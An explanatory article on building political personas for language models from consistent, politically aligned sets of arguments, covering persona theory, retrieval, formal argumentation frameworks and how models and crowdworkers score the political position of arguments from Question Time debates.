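# Building political personas for language models from consistent sets of arguments

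## What is a political persona, and why build one from arguments?

A political persona is a political character that someone asks a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to play. The description of the character can be a single line or a full page of values, policy positions and habits of speech. Researchers use political personas to stand in for survey respondents, play the opponent in a debate and simulate talks between parties trying to form a government.

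Suppose someone tells a chatbot to be a left-wing British voter and asks it about health care. It replies that the National Health Service should stay free and tax-funded, because treatment should depend on how ill people are and not on what they have paid. The person then asks about immigration, and the chatbot replies that Britain should welcome more workers from abroad, because they pay their taxes and it is only fair that treatment goes to those who have paid in. Each reply takes a stance (a position for or against one proposition) that plenty of people on the British left would share, but the reason in the second reply undercuts the reason in the first. An opponent in a debate would probably challenge this inconsistency, but a survey that recorded only "for" and "against" would miss it.

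In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (February 2026) suggested a possible remedy, which is to build the persona from arguments that lean the same way and do not conflict. An argument here is a claim, with or without stated reasons, that a database stores as one unit. Understanding why this might or might not help requires knowing roughly how a language model takes on any persona.

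### How a model comes to speak as someone

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, given the text so far. This distribution is written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where each x is a token. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". The program picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

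The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies at the start. A persona description in the prompt works like the word "eat", making some continuations more likely and others less likely. If the reply about health care is still in the text, it also shifts the probabilities for the reply about immigration, but no separate step compares the two replies. If a researcher puts each question to the model in a fresh prompt, the earlier reply has no influence.

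The probabilities come from training. In the first and longest phase, pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) until it is good at predicting the text in a vast collection of books, articles, code and web forums. In the second phase, post-training, they adjust the parameters further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, and reinforce helpful and accurate replies. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. It changes the model's parameters, whereas a prompt leaves them unchanged and has to be supplied each time.

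In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation of why language models can produce characters. They don't claim it is original, since other writers had proposed versions of it from 2022 onwards. To predict a forum thread well, a model has to track who is speaking, what they want and how they tend to write. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate many people, fictional characters and machines. Post-training then selects one of these characters, the helpful Assistant, and refines it. On this account, a prompt that asks for a left-wing voter makes the model simulate a different character from the range it had already learned.

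Some evidence from inside the models fits the account. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that patterns of internal activity linked to particular character traits form early in pretraining, and that researchers could still use them to steer the finished model. Other evidence fits less well. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when researchers fine-tuned models on stories about human characters with odd habits, such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger, the Assistant picked up the habits. It is hard to think of a character in the pretraining text who would behave like that. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is.

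If it is even roughly right, though, it suggests two reasons why the voter in the example might give inconsistent answers. One is that "left-wing British voter" describes millions of people. A retired trade unionist, a Green councillor and a young doctor would all fit the description, but they would defend the health service on different grounds. A short prompt does not specify which of them the model should play, so its replies may draw on one and then another. The other reason is that the Assistant may interfere. Marks and colleagues discuss a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, first denied it and then affirmed it. They compare the model to an actor working from inconsistent stage directions. A model trained to be even-handed and then told by a user to be partisan is arguably in a similar position.

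### What goes into a persona

Researchers use the word "persona" loosely. The most useful definition here comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026), which treats a persona as the set of characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across everything one speaker writes. Behaviour can vary with the situation, as when people write formally at work and casually to friends, but values must be consistent enough that someone who knows the persona and the situation can predict the behaviour. The voter in the example doesn't meet this standard because their values are inconsistent, and a consistent tone would not change that.

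Descriptions vary a good deal in how much they specify. *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024) took 200,000 descriptions from PersonaHub, a collection of characters that language models had written, and in some runs added only the words "right authoritarian" or "left libertarian". Argyle and colleagues wrote short first-person backstories that gave a person's ideology, party, race, sex, income and age. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the Liverpool and Turing Institute group, has a fuller template, with entries for core values, key policy positions, the proper role of government, economic philosophy, preferred media, trusted figures, style of argument and emotional triggers.

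A fuller description fits fewer personas, but it cannot list every belief that bears on a political question. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, argue that a persona rests on a wider set of assumptions about the world. They imagine two models with the same helpful persona, one of which takes human nature to be good and the other selfish. If asked whether to give a second chance to someone who behaved unfairly, the first may encourage forgiveness and the second caution. Similarly, two personas might both favour generous welfare benefits, one because most claimants can be trusted and the other because the state can check up on them, and their answers would differ once the conversation turned to fraud.

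### Looking up arguments

A designer can give the model things the character might say instead of describing the character in more detail. The standard way to do this is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program searches a store of text for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model then writes its reply with those passages available. Companies also use RAG to make chatbots answer from company documents.

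The search has to work by meaning, since two people can make the same point without a word in common. A second, smaller model therefore turns each passage into an embedding, a list of typically several hundred numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program does the same for the question and then measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

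cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. The bottom line divides this sum by the lengths of the lists as vectors, so the score depends only on their directions. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1 because they point the same way, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0 because they are at right angles. The program ranks the stored passages by this score and keeps the top few.

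"The health service should stay free for everyone" and "the health service should stop being free for everyone" take opposite positions in nearly the same words, so their embeddings are likely to lie close together. A search by similarity alone could easily give a left-wing persona right-wing arguments, so the search must also use information about which side each argument is on. In their August paper, Robinson and colleagues first filter the store by political position and then rank the remaining arguments by similarity. A language model then fills in the persona template, using the five best matches as a guide.

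### What political personas are for

How coherent a persona needs to be, and in what sense, depends on the job.

Political personas have been used longest to simulate surveys. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, thousands of backstories from real participants in American surveys, including three waves of the American National Election Studies. Each participant got one artificial counterpart, and the researchers called the result a "silicon sample". People who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters, so researchers cannot simply ask a model how the country will vote. But if the model captures how voting depends on background, P(V | B), they can take the backgrounds B from a representative national sample and estimate how the population will vote.

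They proposed four tests of whether a model is good enough for this:

- its answers should be indistinguishable from human ones;
- a reader should be able to infer the backstory from the answers;
- the answers should follow naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content;
- the relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data.

The fourth is the most demanding, and it applies to the whole sample. If many real voters hold conflicting views, a good silicon sample has to include such voters in about the right numbers, so a persona builder who removed every conflict would make the sample worse.

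This kind of work has since moved beyond academic research. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes synthetic respondents as a commercial product that has spread faster than the evidence needed to judge it, and notes that Esomar, a market-research association, has issued guidance for buyers. Political campaigns are showing interest in focus groups of artificial voters, and *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) presents interviews on the subject. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has compared synthetic samples with real public opinion, as reported in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026).

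Huang (2026), in *AI as a debate coach*, studied students who used AI to prepare for debates, and a persona that argues back is a natural extension of that. For debate practice, the persona's coherence matters within a single exchange, because students learn very little from an opponent that abandons its own premises when pressed. The platform in the August paper by Robinson and colleagues therefore keeps a commitment store for each speaker, a running list of what the speaker has asserted and not withdrawn.

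A persona of a particular person also has to be faithful to them. In October 2025 John Reid, a Republican candidate for lieutenant governor of Virginia, debated an AI version of the Democrat Ghazala Hashmi after she declined to appear. According to Semafor's *Virginia AI debate highlights new political tactics* (2025), Reid's own team compiled the AI's answers from Hashmi's public comments, so there was no guarantee that they represented her fairly.

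People can also use a persona to practice talking to the other side, which is gentler than debate practice. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, had American partisans chat with a bot whose prompt told it to answer as a typical member of the opposing party, with no scripted positions. Being typical matters most for such a bot. Consistency is not enough, because a caricature can also be consistent, and the researchers point out that a caricature could entrench the misperceptions the conversation is supposed to correct.

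In models of party negotiation, the persona speaks for an organisation. An early example is *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (2024). In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) simulated the talks that followed the 2019 Flemish election. They fine-tuned a separate model for each party and gave it a searchable copy of the party's manifesto, so that the agent would bargain from the party's published commitments. Here, a coherent persona is one that stays faithful to its party's programme. Manifestos are compromises between factions, so a faithful agent may have to defend two promises that conflict.

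The last use is covert propaganda, in which an operator runs artificial accounts that pose as ordinary citizens. Their personas need to be coherent enough that nobody becomes suspicious.

### The proposal and what it leaves open

Consistent arguments would help the debating partner and, unfortunately, the fake citizen, but their value for surveys is much less clear. Robinson and colleagues did not tie their February proposal to any one of these uses. They mainly built and checked a database of arguments from the BBC discussion programme *Question Time*, which records each argument's political position and which other arguments it supports or attacks. In explaining why they stored single arguments instead of whole speeches, they say that systems which emulate political personas need "ideologically aligned retrieval and coherent argumentative generation". They leave building personas with "internally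 consistent and politically aligned argument sets" to future work, and their conclusion lists politically aligned personas among the next steps.

That phrase sets two separate requirements. The arguments must be consistent, meaning that none attacks another, and aligned, meaning that they all fall in the same part of the left-right scale. The two replies about the health service and immigration could well be aligned, but they would still not be consistent. The persona procedure in the August paper selects arguments for alignment and relevance to the topic, but does not check whether the five it chooses conflict with one another, so it carries out only part of the February plan.

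Arguments are a reasonable basis for a persona because they contain reasons, which the imagined voter got wrong and a label such as "left-wing" leaves out. Anyone can read the retrieved arguments to see what the persona was based on, and can replace one without retraining the model. However, a prompt only shifts probabilities, so a model may still contradict an argument in its prompt. The retrieved set also may not express any one person's outlook, because the arguments in a television debate come from many speakers. Five arguments might agree on every point and still not form what Minder and colleagues mean by a persona, since no single speaker need have held all five. The proposal ultimately seeks ideological coherence, in which positions and reasons on many issues fit together as one recognisable outlook, and a set of arguments that merely don't conflict may fall well short of that.

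For this approach to work, we need to define what counts as a conflict between two political arguments, and removing conflicts has to produce an outlook that people would recognise. A program also has to tell reliably which side an argument is on. Putting retrieved arguments in the prompt may be enough to improve a persona, or lasting partisanship may have to be trained in. The character then has to stay consistent through a long conversation that moves across many issues. Even a persona that passes all of these tests has to be compared with actual citizens, whose opinions may be much less orderly. If people do find such personas believable, we also need to consider who will use them and on whom.

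## What makes a set of arguments consistent, and is that the same as politically coherent?

A set of arguments is consistent if there are no attacks within it, aligned if its arguments all fall in one part of the left-right scale, and coherent if they express a recognisable outlook. None of these properties guarantees another. Six invented arguments about British health policy, with invented position scores from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right), are enough to show most of this.

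| | Argument | Position score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Raise taxes to pay for the health service | 30 |
| B | Recruit more nurses from abroad | 32 |
| C | Limit foreign recruitment, to protect low wages | 38 |
| D | Cut taxes, to help the economy grow | 70 |
| E | Competition between hospitals shortens waiting lists | 68 |
| F | Let patients choose their hospital | 52 |

A and D attack each other, and so do B and C. Nothing attacks E or F.

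### Sets that can defend themselves

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out a theory of conflict that ignores what the arguments say and looks only at which attacks which. An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a set of ordered pairs drawn from it. If the pair (X, Y) is in attacks, then X attacks Y. Dung defines three properties that a set S of arguments can have:

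- S is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and, whenever any argument Y attacks a member of S, some member of S attacks Y.
- S is preferred if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.

A conflict-free set of arguments is consistent. Admissibility also requires the set to contain an answer to every attack from outside. Dung illustrates this with two people whose countries are at war. One says that their government cannot negotiate because the other side doesn't recognise it. The other replies that the lack of recognition is mutual. These two arguments attack each other, and if the exchange stopped there, neither speaker would have won. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which attacks the reply and goes unanswered. The reply is still conflict-free, but it is no longer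 admissible, and the only preferred set consists of the first speaker's two arguments. A debating persona needs an admissible set because otherwise an opponent could raise an objection that nothing in the set answers.

In the health example every attack is mutual, so any argument under attack can hit back at its attacker, and every conflict-free set is admissible. Finding the preferred sets is then a matter of adding arguments until no more will fit. E and F conflict with nothing, so every preferred set contains both. A and D cannot appear together, but a set with neither of them has room for one, so a preferred set contains exactly one of the two. The same reasoning applies to B and C. Two choices with two options each give four preferred sets:

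{A, B, E, F}, {A, C, E, F}, {D, B, E, F} and {D, C, E, F}.

Dung proves that every framework has at least one preferred set, although it may be empty. He also defines a more cautious alternative, the grounded set. It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds those they defend, and repeats until there is nothing to add. Here it contains only E and F. A persona built from it would have opinions about hospital competition but none about tax or immigration, which make up most of the example's political content.

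### Aligned sets that conflict, and consistent sets that don't align

For their August personas, Robinson and colleagues kept arguments scoring 20 to 40 for the left and 60 to 80 for the right. Of the six arguments, the left-wing filter would keep A, B and C. Their scores are within eight points of one another, so the set is aligned, but B and C attack each other. A persona with all three in its prompt could call for more foreign nurses in one answer and fewer in the next, and a commitment store would then hold both claims.

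The set D, B, E and F, by contrast, is consistent, but its scores run from 32 to 70. None of the four preferred sets is aligned, because each contains E, which scores 68, and B or C from the left. A preferred set has to be as large as possible, so it includes every argument that nothing attacks, whatever its politics. Computing preferred sets over a whole database of television debate would therefore produce large, politically mixed personas.

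One remedy is to filter by score before looking for preferred sets, which gives {A, B} and {A, C} on the left and {D, E} on the right, all aligned and consistent. But the filter also removes the other side's attacks. Suppose the database held another argument, scored 75, that attacked A and that only E attacked. {A, B} would look safe after filtering, but a left-wing persona built from it would have no reply when a right-wing opponent used the new argument. It is probably better to choose members from the arguments that pass the filter and test their defence against the whole database.

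Political coherence differs from both consistency and alignment. Whatever their scores, a free-market liberal might well support D, B, E and F (low taxes, open recruitment, competition and patient choice). A coherent outlook therefore need not be aligned, at least on a single left-right scale. It need not be consistent either, since someone could believe A, B and C, feel the tension between B and C, and still be instantly recognisable as a Labour voter.

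### Where the attacks come from

Dung takes the attacks between arguments as given, so someone still has to decide which political arguments conflict. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, a tutorial by Modgil and Prakken, shows how to derive the attacks from the structure of the arguments. In ASPIC+, an argument applies rules to premises to reach a conclusion. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion, as in a mathematical proof, while a defeasible rule only creates a presumption in its favour. Premises are either axioms, which cannot be attacked, or ordinary premises, which can.

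Suppose a speaker states B in full as "hospitals have thousands of unfilled nursing posts, so they should recruit abroad". An opponent can attack it in three ways. Undermining means denying a premise, for instance by saying that hospitals have filled the posts. Rebutting means arguing for the opposite conclusion, as C does. Undercutting means accepting the premise but denying that it supports the conclusion. An opponent might say that many of these posts have no budget, so a vacancy is no reason to recruit anyone. Strict steps can't be attacked in any of these ways, so an opponent who rejects the conclusion of one has to attack something earlier in the argument.

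Robinson and colleagues stored their February database as a reduced ASPIC+ theory with only ordinary premises and defeasible rules. By Modgil and Prakken's results, a system with no strict rules or axioms always gives consistent conclusions. However, this is a weak guarantee, because "consistent" then means only that no accepted claim appears alongside its direct negation. For example, a government can do any two of "cut taxes", "spend more on health" and "borrow less", but it can't do all three unless it cuts other spending. A program that looked for attacks between pairs would miss this conflict.

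A strict rule could catch the problem by stating that lower taxes and higher health spending, with no cuts elsewhere, mean more borrowing. Modgil and Prakken recommend adding the transpositions (reversed forms) of every strict rule, such as "lower taxes and less borrowing, with no cuts elsewhere, mean no extra health spending". Any two of lower taxes, higher health spending and less borrowing then form an argument against the third. The set D, B, E and F could have this problem, since nurses cost money and D reduces revenue. Adding a promise not to borrow would reveal the conflict.

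Leaving out the transpositions can produce a contradiction. In one of the tutorial's examples, a man wears a ring, so he is presumably married, and he is a party animal, so he is presumably a bachelor. A strict rule states that married men are not bachelors. If the transposed rule, that bachelors are not married, is missing, and the presumption about party animals ranks above the one about rings, no argument defeats any other, and the accepted set concludes both that he is a bachelor and that he isn't. Adding the transposed rule removes the contradiction, because the argument from partying then defeats the claim that he is married. Researchers are still working on how to guarantee consistency. *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (2026) presents its system as probably the first ASPIC-style one to meet all five standard conditions for preferred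 sets while allowing both rebuttals and undercuts and avoiding the drawbacks of an earlier restriction on rebuttal.

For a persona builder, missing data may matter more than missing rules. The attacks in the February database come from expert annotations of 30 episodes of *Question Time*. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.56 on the Combined Argument Similarity Score. They presumably recorded only the attacks that speakers made during a programme. If so, two arguments from different episodes could directly contradict each other with no attack on record, and finding no attacks within a set would be fairly weak evidence that it is consistent.

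### How hard the computations are

Checking a small set is easy. Five arguments make ten pairs, and a program can look up each pair in the database almost instantly. Robinson and colleagues could easily have added this check to their August procedure. Checking that a set is admissible is also quick.

Questions about the whole database are harder. The February version holds 23,228 arguments, and the number of subsets has nearly 7,000 digits, so no program can go through them all. Dvořák and Dunne, in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, explain how computer scientists classify such problems. A problem is in the class P if some program always solves it efficiently, which by convention means in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. It is in NP if a program can efficiently check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, and in coNP if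 a program can do the same for a proof that the answer is no. The hardest problems in a class are called "complete" for it, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve the NP-complete or coNP-complete ones.

*Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models* (2019) lists complexity results for preferred sets. Deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred set is NP-complete. Deciding whether a given set is preferred is coNP-complete, and deciding whether an argument belongs to every preferred set is complete for Π₂ᴾ, a class computer scientists believe is harder still. Computing the grounded set takes only polynomial time.

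These are worst cases. *Augmenting Tractable Fragments of Abstract Argumentation* (2011) treats frameworks in which all attacks are mutual as easy, and the health example is of this type. A real political database won't be, because undercutting attacks usually run in one direction. But a persona designer rarely needs to answer the hard questions. The designer needs only one good set, which can be built up from a few arguments and checked along the way.

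Choosing between sets is harder. Every independent dispute like the one between A and D doubles the number of preferred sets, so 20 such disputes give 1,048,576 sets. Under Dung's theory, all of them are equally acceptable, but most probably don't match the views of any real person.

### Values, interests and loyalty

One could object that logic does not hold ideologies together. People often hold two opinions together even though one does not imply the other. The link may be a value the opinions share, an interest they serve, or simply a party that supports both. The political scientist Philip Converse used the term "constraint" for how far one opinion predicts another, which covers all these links. If most of them have little to do with logic, removing contradictions is a small part of building a believable persona.

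This criticism of Dung's framework seems right, but an extension of the framework partly answers it. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) attaches a value to each argument and describes an audience by how it ranks the values. Its example is the dispute over taxes. Both sides agree that higher taxes promote equality and lower taxes promote enterprise, and both think equality and enterprise are good, but they differ over which they want more.

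Bench-Capon adds to Dung's framework a set of values V, a function val that gives each argument one value, and a set of audiences. If X attacks Y, then X defeats Y for a given audience unless that audience ranks val(Y) above val(X), in which case the attack fails. Dung's definitions then apply to the remaining attacks. Bench-Capon proves that each audience has exactly one preferred set if no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value.

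In the health example, suppose that A and C promote equality, B and E promote care for patients, D promotes enterprise and F promotes choice. Each of the four preferred sets then corresponds to a particular ranking of equality, care and enterprise.

| Ranking of values | Preferred set | Position scores |
|---|---|---|
| Equality above both care and enterprise | A, C, E, F | 30, 38, 68, 52 |
| Care, then equality, then enterprise | A, B, E, F | 30, 32, 68, 52 |
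| Enterprise, then equality, then care | D, C, E, F | 70, 38, 68, 52 |
| Care and enterprise both above equality | D, B, E, F | 70, 32, 68, 52 |

Ranking equality last explains the free-market liberal's set. Requiring a ranking also greatly reduces the number of possible sets, because three values have only six possible orders. If each of the 20 disputes sets one of these values against another, at most six of the million or so preferred sets fit one of those orders. A persona that takes A over D ranks equality above enterprise, so we can predict its position in every other dispute between those two values, even though no argument implies another.

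The same method can identify a set that is consistent and aligned but not coherent. Suppose we add argument G, "pay care-home staff more, even if councils can then afford fewer places", which has a score of 35 and promotes equality. The opposing argument, H, is "hold down care-home pay, so that councils can afford more places", which promotes care. B and G are both left-wing and neither attacks the other. But B beats C only for an audience that ranks care above equality, and G beats H only for one that ranks equality above care, so no ranking supports both B and G.

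But a person who believes B and G isn't necessarily confused. They might reasonably give equality more weight where wages are lowest, which a fixed ranking cannot express. Bench-Capon's theory also allows each argument only one value, although A arguably promotes both equality and care. *Preference based argumentation arguments supporting multiple values* generalises the theory so that an argument can promote several values.

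An audience can also accept an argument together with one that attacks it. Bench-Capon discusses the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and takes some from Carla's house to save his life. The argument that Hal infringed Carla's property rights attacks the argument that he was justified. For an audience that ranks life above property, the attack fails, and in one version of the case this audience accepts both arguments. People often reason this way, saying that it was wrong to take her property but that he had to. However, the accepted set is not conflict-free by Dung's definition. A persona held to strict consistency could not admit that a policy it supports has drawbacks.

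Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, draw on the philosopher John Searle to defend the role of values. Beliefs about the past and present have to fit the world, and there is only one world. In deciding what to do, people try to make the world fit their desires, so perfectly rational people with perfect information could still disagree. On this view, it is rational to appeal to values in political reasoning. Values don't determine facts, though, so the theory treats truth as the highest value for every audience. E is largely a factual claim. If good evidence showed that competition made waiting lists longer, no ranking of values could justify accepting E. A real partisan might go on believing it anyway, so a persona built this way could easily be more reasonable than the voter it represents.

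Interests fit into the scheme fairly well because Atkinson and Bench-Capon use "values" broadly, to cover aspirations and even tastes. A nurse's concern for their own pay could be one of the values. Group loyalty is harder to fit. The function val assigns a value to an argument according to what the argument would promote, but loyalty depends on who is making the argument, and the position it favors can reverse when a party changes its policy. A designer could add "what my party supports" as a value and relabel the arguments after each change, but the framework would then only reproduce the party's positions.

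A ranking also cannot exclude an argument that has no attackers. In the table above, every audience accepts E, including the one that puts equality first, although a socialist might reject an argument that praises competition. To keep E out of a socialist persona, the database would need a counterargument, perhaps that competition drains money from hospitals in poor areas. The February database does contain attacks, but Robinson and colleagues built it without preferences, so someone would have to give each argument a value before a ranking could be used to choose among them. The computation would then be manageable, because a persona has only one ranking, and the hard problems in value-based frameworks involve deciding whether an argument is acceptable to some audience or to all of them.

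## How can a system tell which side an argument is on?

An argument can take a stance for or against a particular proposal, and it can also belong to the left or the right. In *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026) reviewed 227 papers and concluded that stance and ideology are different properties. A stance always has a target, such as a politician or a policy, whereas an ideology is a stable outlook that applies to many targets. The *Question Time* database gives every argument a left-right position but records much less about stance, mainly through support and attack links.

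### From a television debate to a score

The debates come from *QT30* (Hautli-Janisz, Kikteva and colleagues, 2022), an existing collection drawn from 30 episodes broadcast between May 2020 and November 2021. Trained student annotators, 38 in all, cut the transcripts into the smallest units that play a part in an argument and rewrote each unit so that it makes sense on its own. For example, when the panellist Paul Polman said that a question about climate pledges was "a pertinent one", the annotator had to add what the question was. This matters for retrieval, because a search program finds a unit without the conversation around it.

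The students then marked where one unit supports, attacks or rephrases another. Only 976 of the 10,818 links are attacks, and in 636 of those the speaker is attacking something they said themselves, leaving 340 attacks between different speakers. Over 90% of the links fall within a single excerpt of roughly 150 to 250 words. A missing attack is therefore even weaker evidence of consistency than it seemed earlier.

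Robinson and colleagues converted the collection into a database of 23,228 arguments, each pairing a speaker's words with the rewritten version. The database also contains 50,905 relations, including links that only record the order in which people spoke. To place the arguments politically, they extended the method in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* (Le Mens and Gallego, 2023). Le Mens and Gallego asked models where single tweets and sentences stood on a scale, then averaged the answers to place politicians and longer texts.

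In the new version, 22 language models gave each argument a position score from 0 to 100, or "NA" if it had no political content. Each model scored each argument five times, because its answers can vary even at settings meant to make them repeatable. This gave 110 answers per argument and about 2.6 million in total.

Robinson and colleagues also pooled the answers into three ensembles. One contains all 22 models and another contains the five that reason step by step before answering. The third contains 12 models and was a late addition, after it emerged that some smaller models gave a score to everything, including remarks like "I agree". (The published rule admits any model that gave more scores than NAs. That would let in the very models it was meant to exclude, so the inequality may be the wrong way round.)

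### Do people agree on what is political?

The first human study tested only whether an argument is political. The researchers picked 400 arguments that the 12-model ensemble confidently classified as political, 400 that it confidently classified as not political, and 200 on which it was split. Six hundred crowdworkers in the UK each labelled five arguments, so every argument received three labels.

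They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the labels were shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for systematic disagreement. Suppose two people label ten arguments, and both say "political" for six, both say "not political" for two, and they disagree on the other two. Dₒ is then 0.2. Of their 20 labels, 14 are "political" and 6 are not, so two labels drawn at random would differ with probability (2 × 14 × 6) / (20 × 19), which makes Dₑ about 0.44. Alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.44, or about 0.55, even though the two people agreed on 80% of the arguments.

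| Alpha in the first study | All 1,000 arguments | Models confident (800) | Models split (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among annotators | 0.305 | 0.317 | 0.259 |
| Among models | 0.485 | 0.578 | −0.048 |
| Between annotators and models (median) | – | 0.424 | negative |

The paper's abstract gives 0.578 as the agreement between humans and models. This appears to be a mistake, because the body reports 0.578 as the agreement among the models and 0.424 as the agreement between humans and models. The 0.578 figure probably overstates how much the models agree, since the researchers chose those 800 arguments because the models were confident about them.

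Robinson and colleagues think people and models struggle with the same ambiguous cases. The annotators' agreement supports this only weakly, since their alpha was barely higher on the supposedly clear arguments (0.317) than on the ambiguous ones (0.259). On the clear ones, the ensembles matched the majority of annotators about 71% of the time. With annotators this divided, it's hard to know whether the models or the majority were wrong about the rest.

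### Comparing two arguments at a time

The task itself may have been the problem, because people find it hard to place a single item on a scale but much easier to say which of two items has more of some quality. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason for judging the quality of arguments in pairs. Comparisons may also suit models. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) asked models which of two American federal agencies people perceive as more liberal, partly because nobody knows what scale a model is using when it produces a number.

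The drawback is cost, as 23,228 arguments make about 270 million pairs. Robinson and colleagues therefore kept the models' single scores and used human comparisons to check a sample of them. To turn comparisons into a ranking, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument i a number θᵢ. Here a higher number means further right, and the probability that someone judges i to be further right than j is

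p(i > j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

Among the health arguments from earlier, suppose three quarters of annotators put D (cut taxes) to the right of F (let patients choose their hospital), and two thirds put F to the right of A (raise taxes). Those are odds of 3 to 1 and 2 to 1. If we set θ for A at 0, then θ is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for F and ln 6 ≈ 1.79 for D. The model then predicts that 6/(6 + 1), or about 86%, of annotators would put D to the right of A, although nobody compared those two.

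A modest number of comparisons can rank a large set of arguments this way, but only if a single number can represent each argument's position from left to right. If most people put D to the right of F, F to the right of A, and A to the right of D, no set of numbers will fit all three judgments.

For the second study, the researchers took 100 arguments that all three annotators had called political and that covered the range of model scores, though none had an average score below 10 or above 90. They selected 934 of the 4,950 possible pairs, including 318 in which both arguments came from the same ten-point band. A group of 936 crowdworkers judged the pairs. Each pair got six answers, three to "which is more left-wing?" and three to "which is more right-wing?". The researchers also converted the models' scores into comparisons, counting two scores in the same band as a tie. They fitted a Bradley-Terry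 ranking to each set of comparisons, then compared the rankings using a version of alpha that penalises large differences in rank more than small ones.

| Rankings compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Left-worded and right-worded questions | 0.889 |
| Humans and single models, all pairs | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| Humans and ensembles, all pairs | about 0.80 |
| Humans and the best single model, confident pairs | 0.858 |
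| Humans and ensembles, confident pairs | 0.69 to 0.79 |

A pair counted as confident if at least three quarters of the human judgements and at least three quarters of the 12-model ensemble's judgements agreed. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, scored best on these pairs, and three other models scored within 0.01 of it. All 22 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

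These results are encouraging, but the contrast with the first study is smaller than it looks. The 0.305 measures how far individual annotators agreed, whereas the 0.889 compares two rankings that each average over hundreds of people. An average opinion about what is left-wing can be stable even if individuals often disagree, as they did in the second study. All three annotators gave the same answer for only 28% of pairs in the left-worded version and 23% in the right-worded one.

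The 0.858 is also hard to use in practice, because finding the confident pairs requires human judgements, which the other 23,128 arguments in the database don't have.

The models did worse on individual pairs than the rankings suggest. The best single model scored 0.645 on all pairs in macro F1, an accuracy measure on which random guessing gets 0.5. The two human rankings scored 0.79 and 0.83, although both had contributed to the answers used for marking. Many of the pairs were close calls, which a persona builder can mostly ignore. Robinson and colleagues only needed to separate arguments scoring 20 to 40 from those scoring 60 to 80, and a roughly correct order is probably enough for that.

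### How much a cut-off can bear

A filter with fixed cut-offs depends on the exact scores as well as their order, and the scores depend partly on how the model is asked for them. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models score the same texts on 16 different scales. The scales differed in length and in whether they allowed decimals or negative numbers. After all the scores were converted to a range from 0 to 1, changing one feature of the scale moved a score by about 0.10 on average. About 20% of texts also moved between the low, middle and high thirds of the range. Giving the models a detailed scoring guide did not help.

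These averages cover political leaning, sentiment and toxicity. Toxicity was the most sensitive of the three, so the effect on political leaning is probably somewhat smaller. The longest scale also had only 21 points. But if a shift of 0.10 carried over to a scale from 0 to 100, it would be ten points, half the width of the left-wing band. An argument that scored 35 might have scored 45 on another scale and been left out of the persona. Averaging 110 answers does not fix this, because every model used the same scale. Defining the left as, say, the leftmost quarter of the political arguments might be safer, because their order would stay the same if all the scores shifted together.

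### Labelling the speaker instead

Another approach is to label each argument with its author's politics, so no model has to judge the argument. *Overview of PerpectiveArg2024* (Falk, Waldis and Gurevych, 2024) describes a competition built on this idea. The data came from SmartVote, a Swiss website that recommends candidates to voters. Politicians fill in a questionnaire there and can explain their answers. The explanations supplied about 41,000 arguments on 266 issues, and the answers place each politician on two axes, left-right and liberal-conservative.

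Six teams built systems to retrieve arguments on a given issue. In some rounds, the systems also had to match a characteristic of the author, such as being left-wing or under 35. The table gives the best team's relevance score in each round, out of 100.

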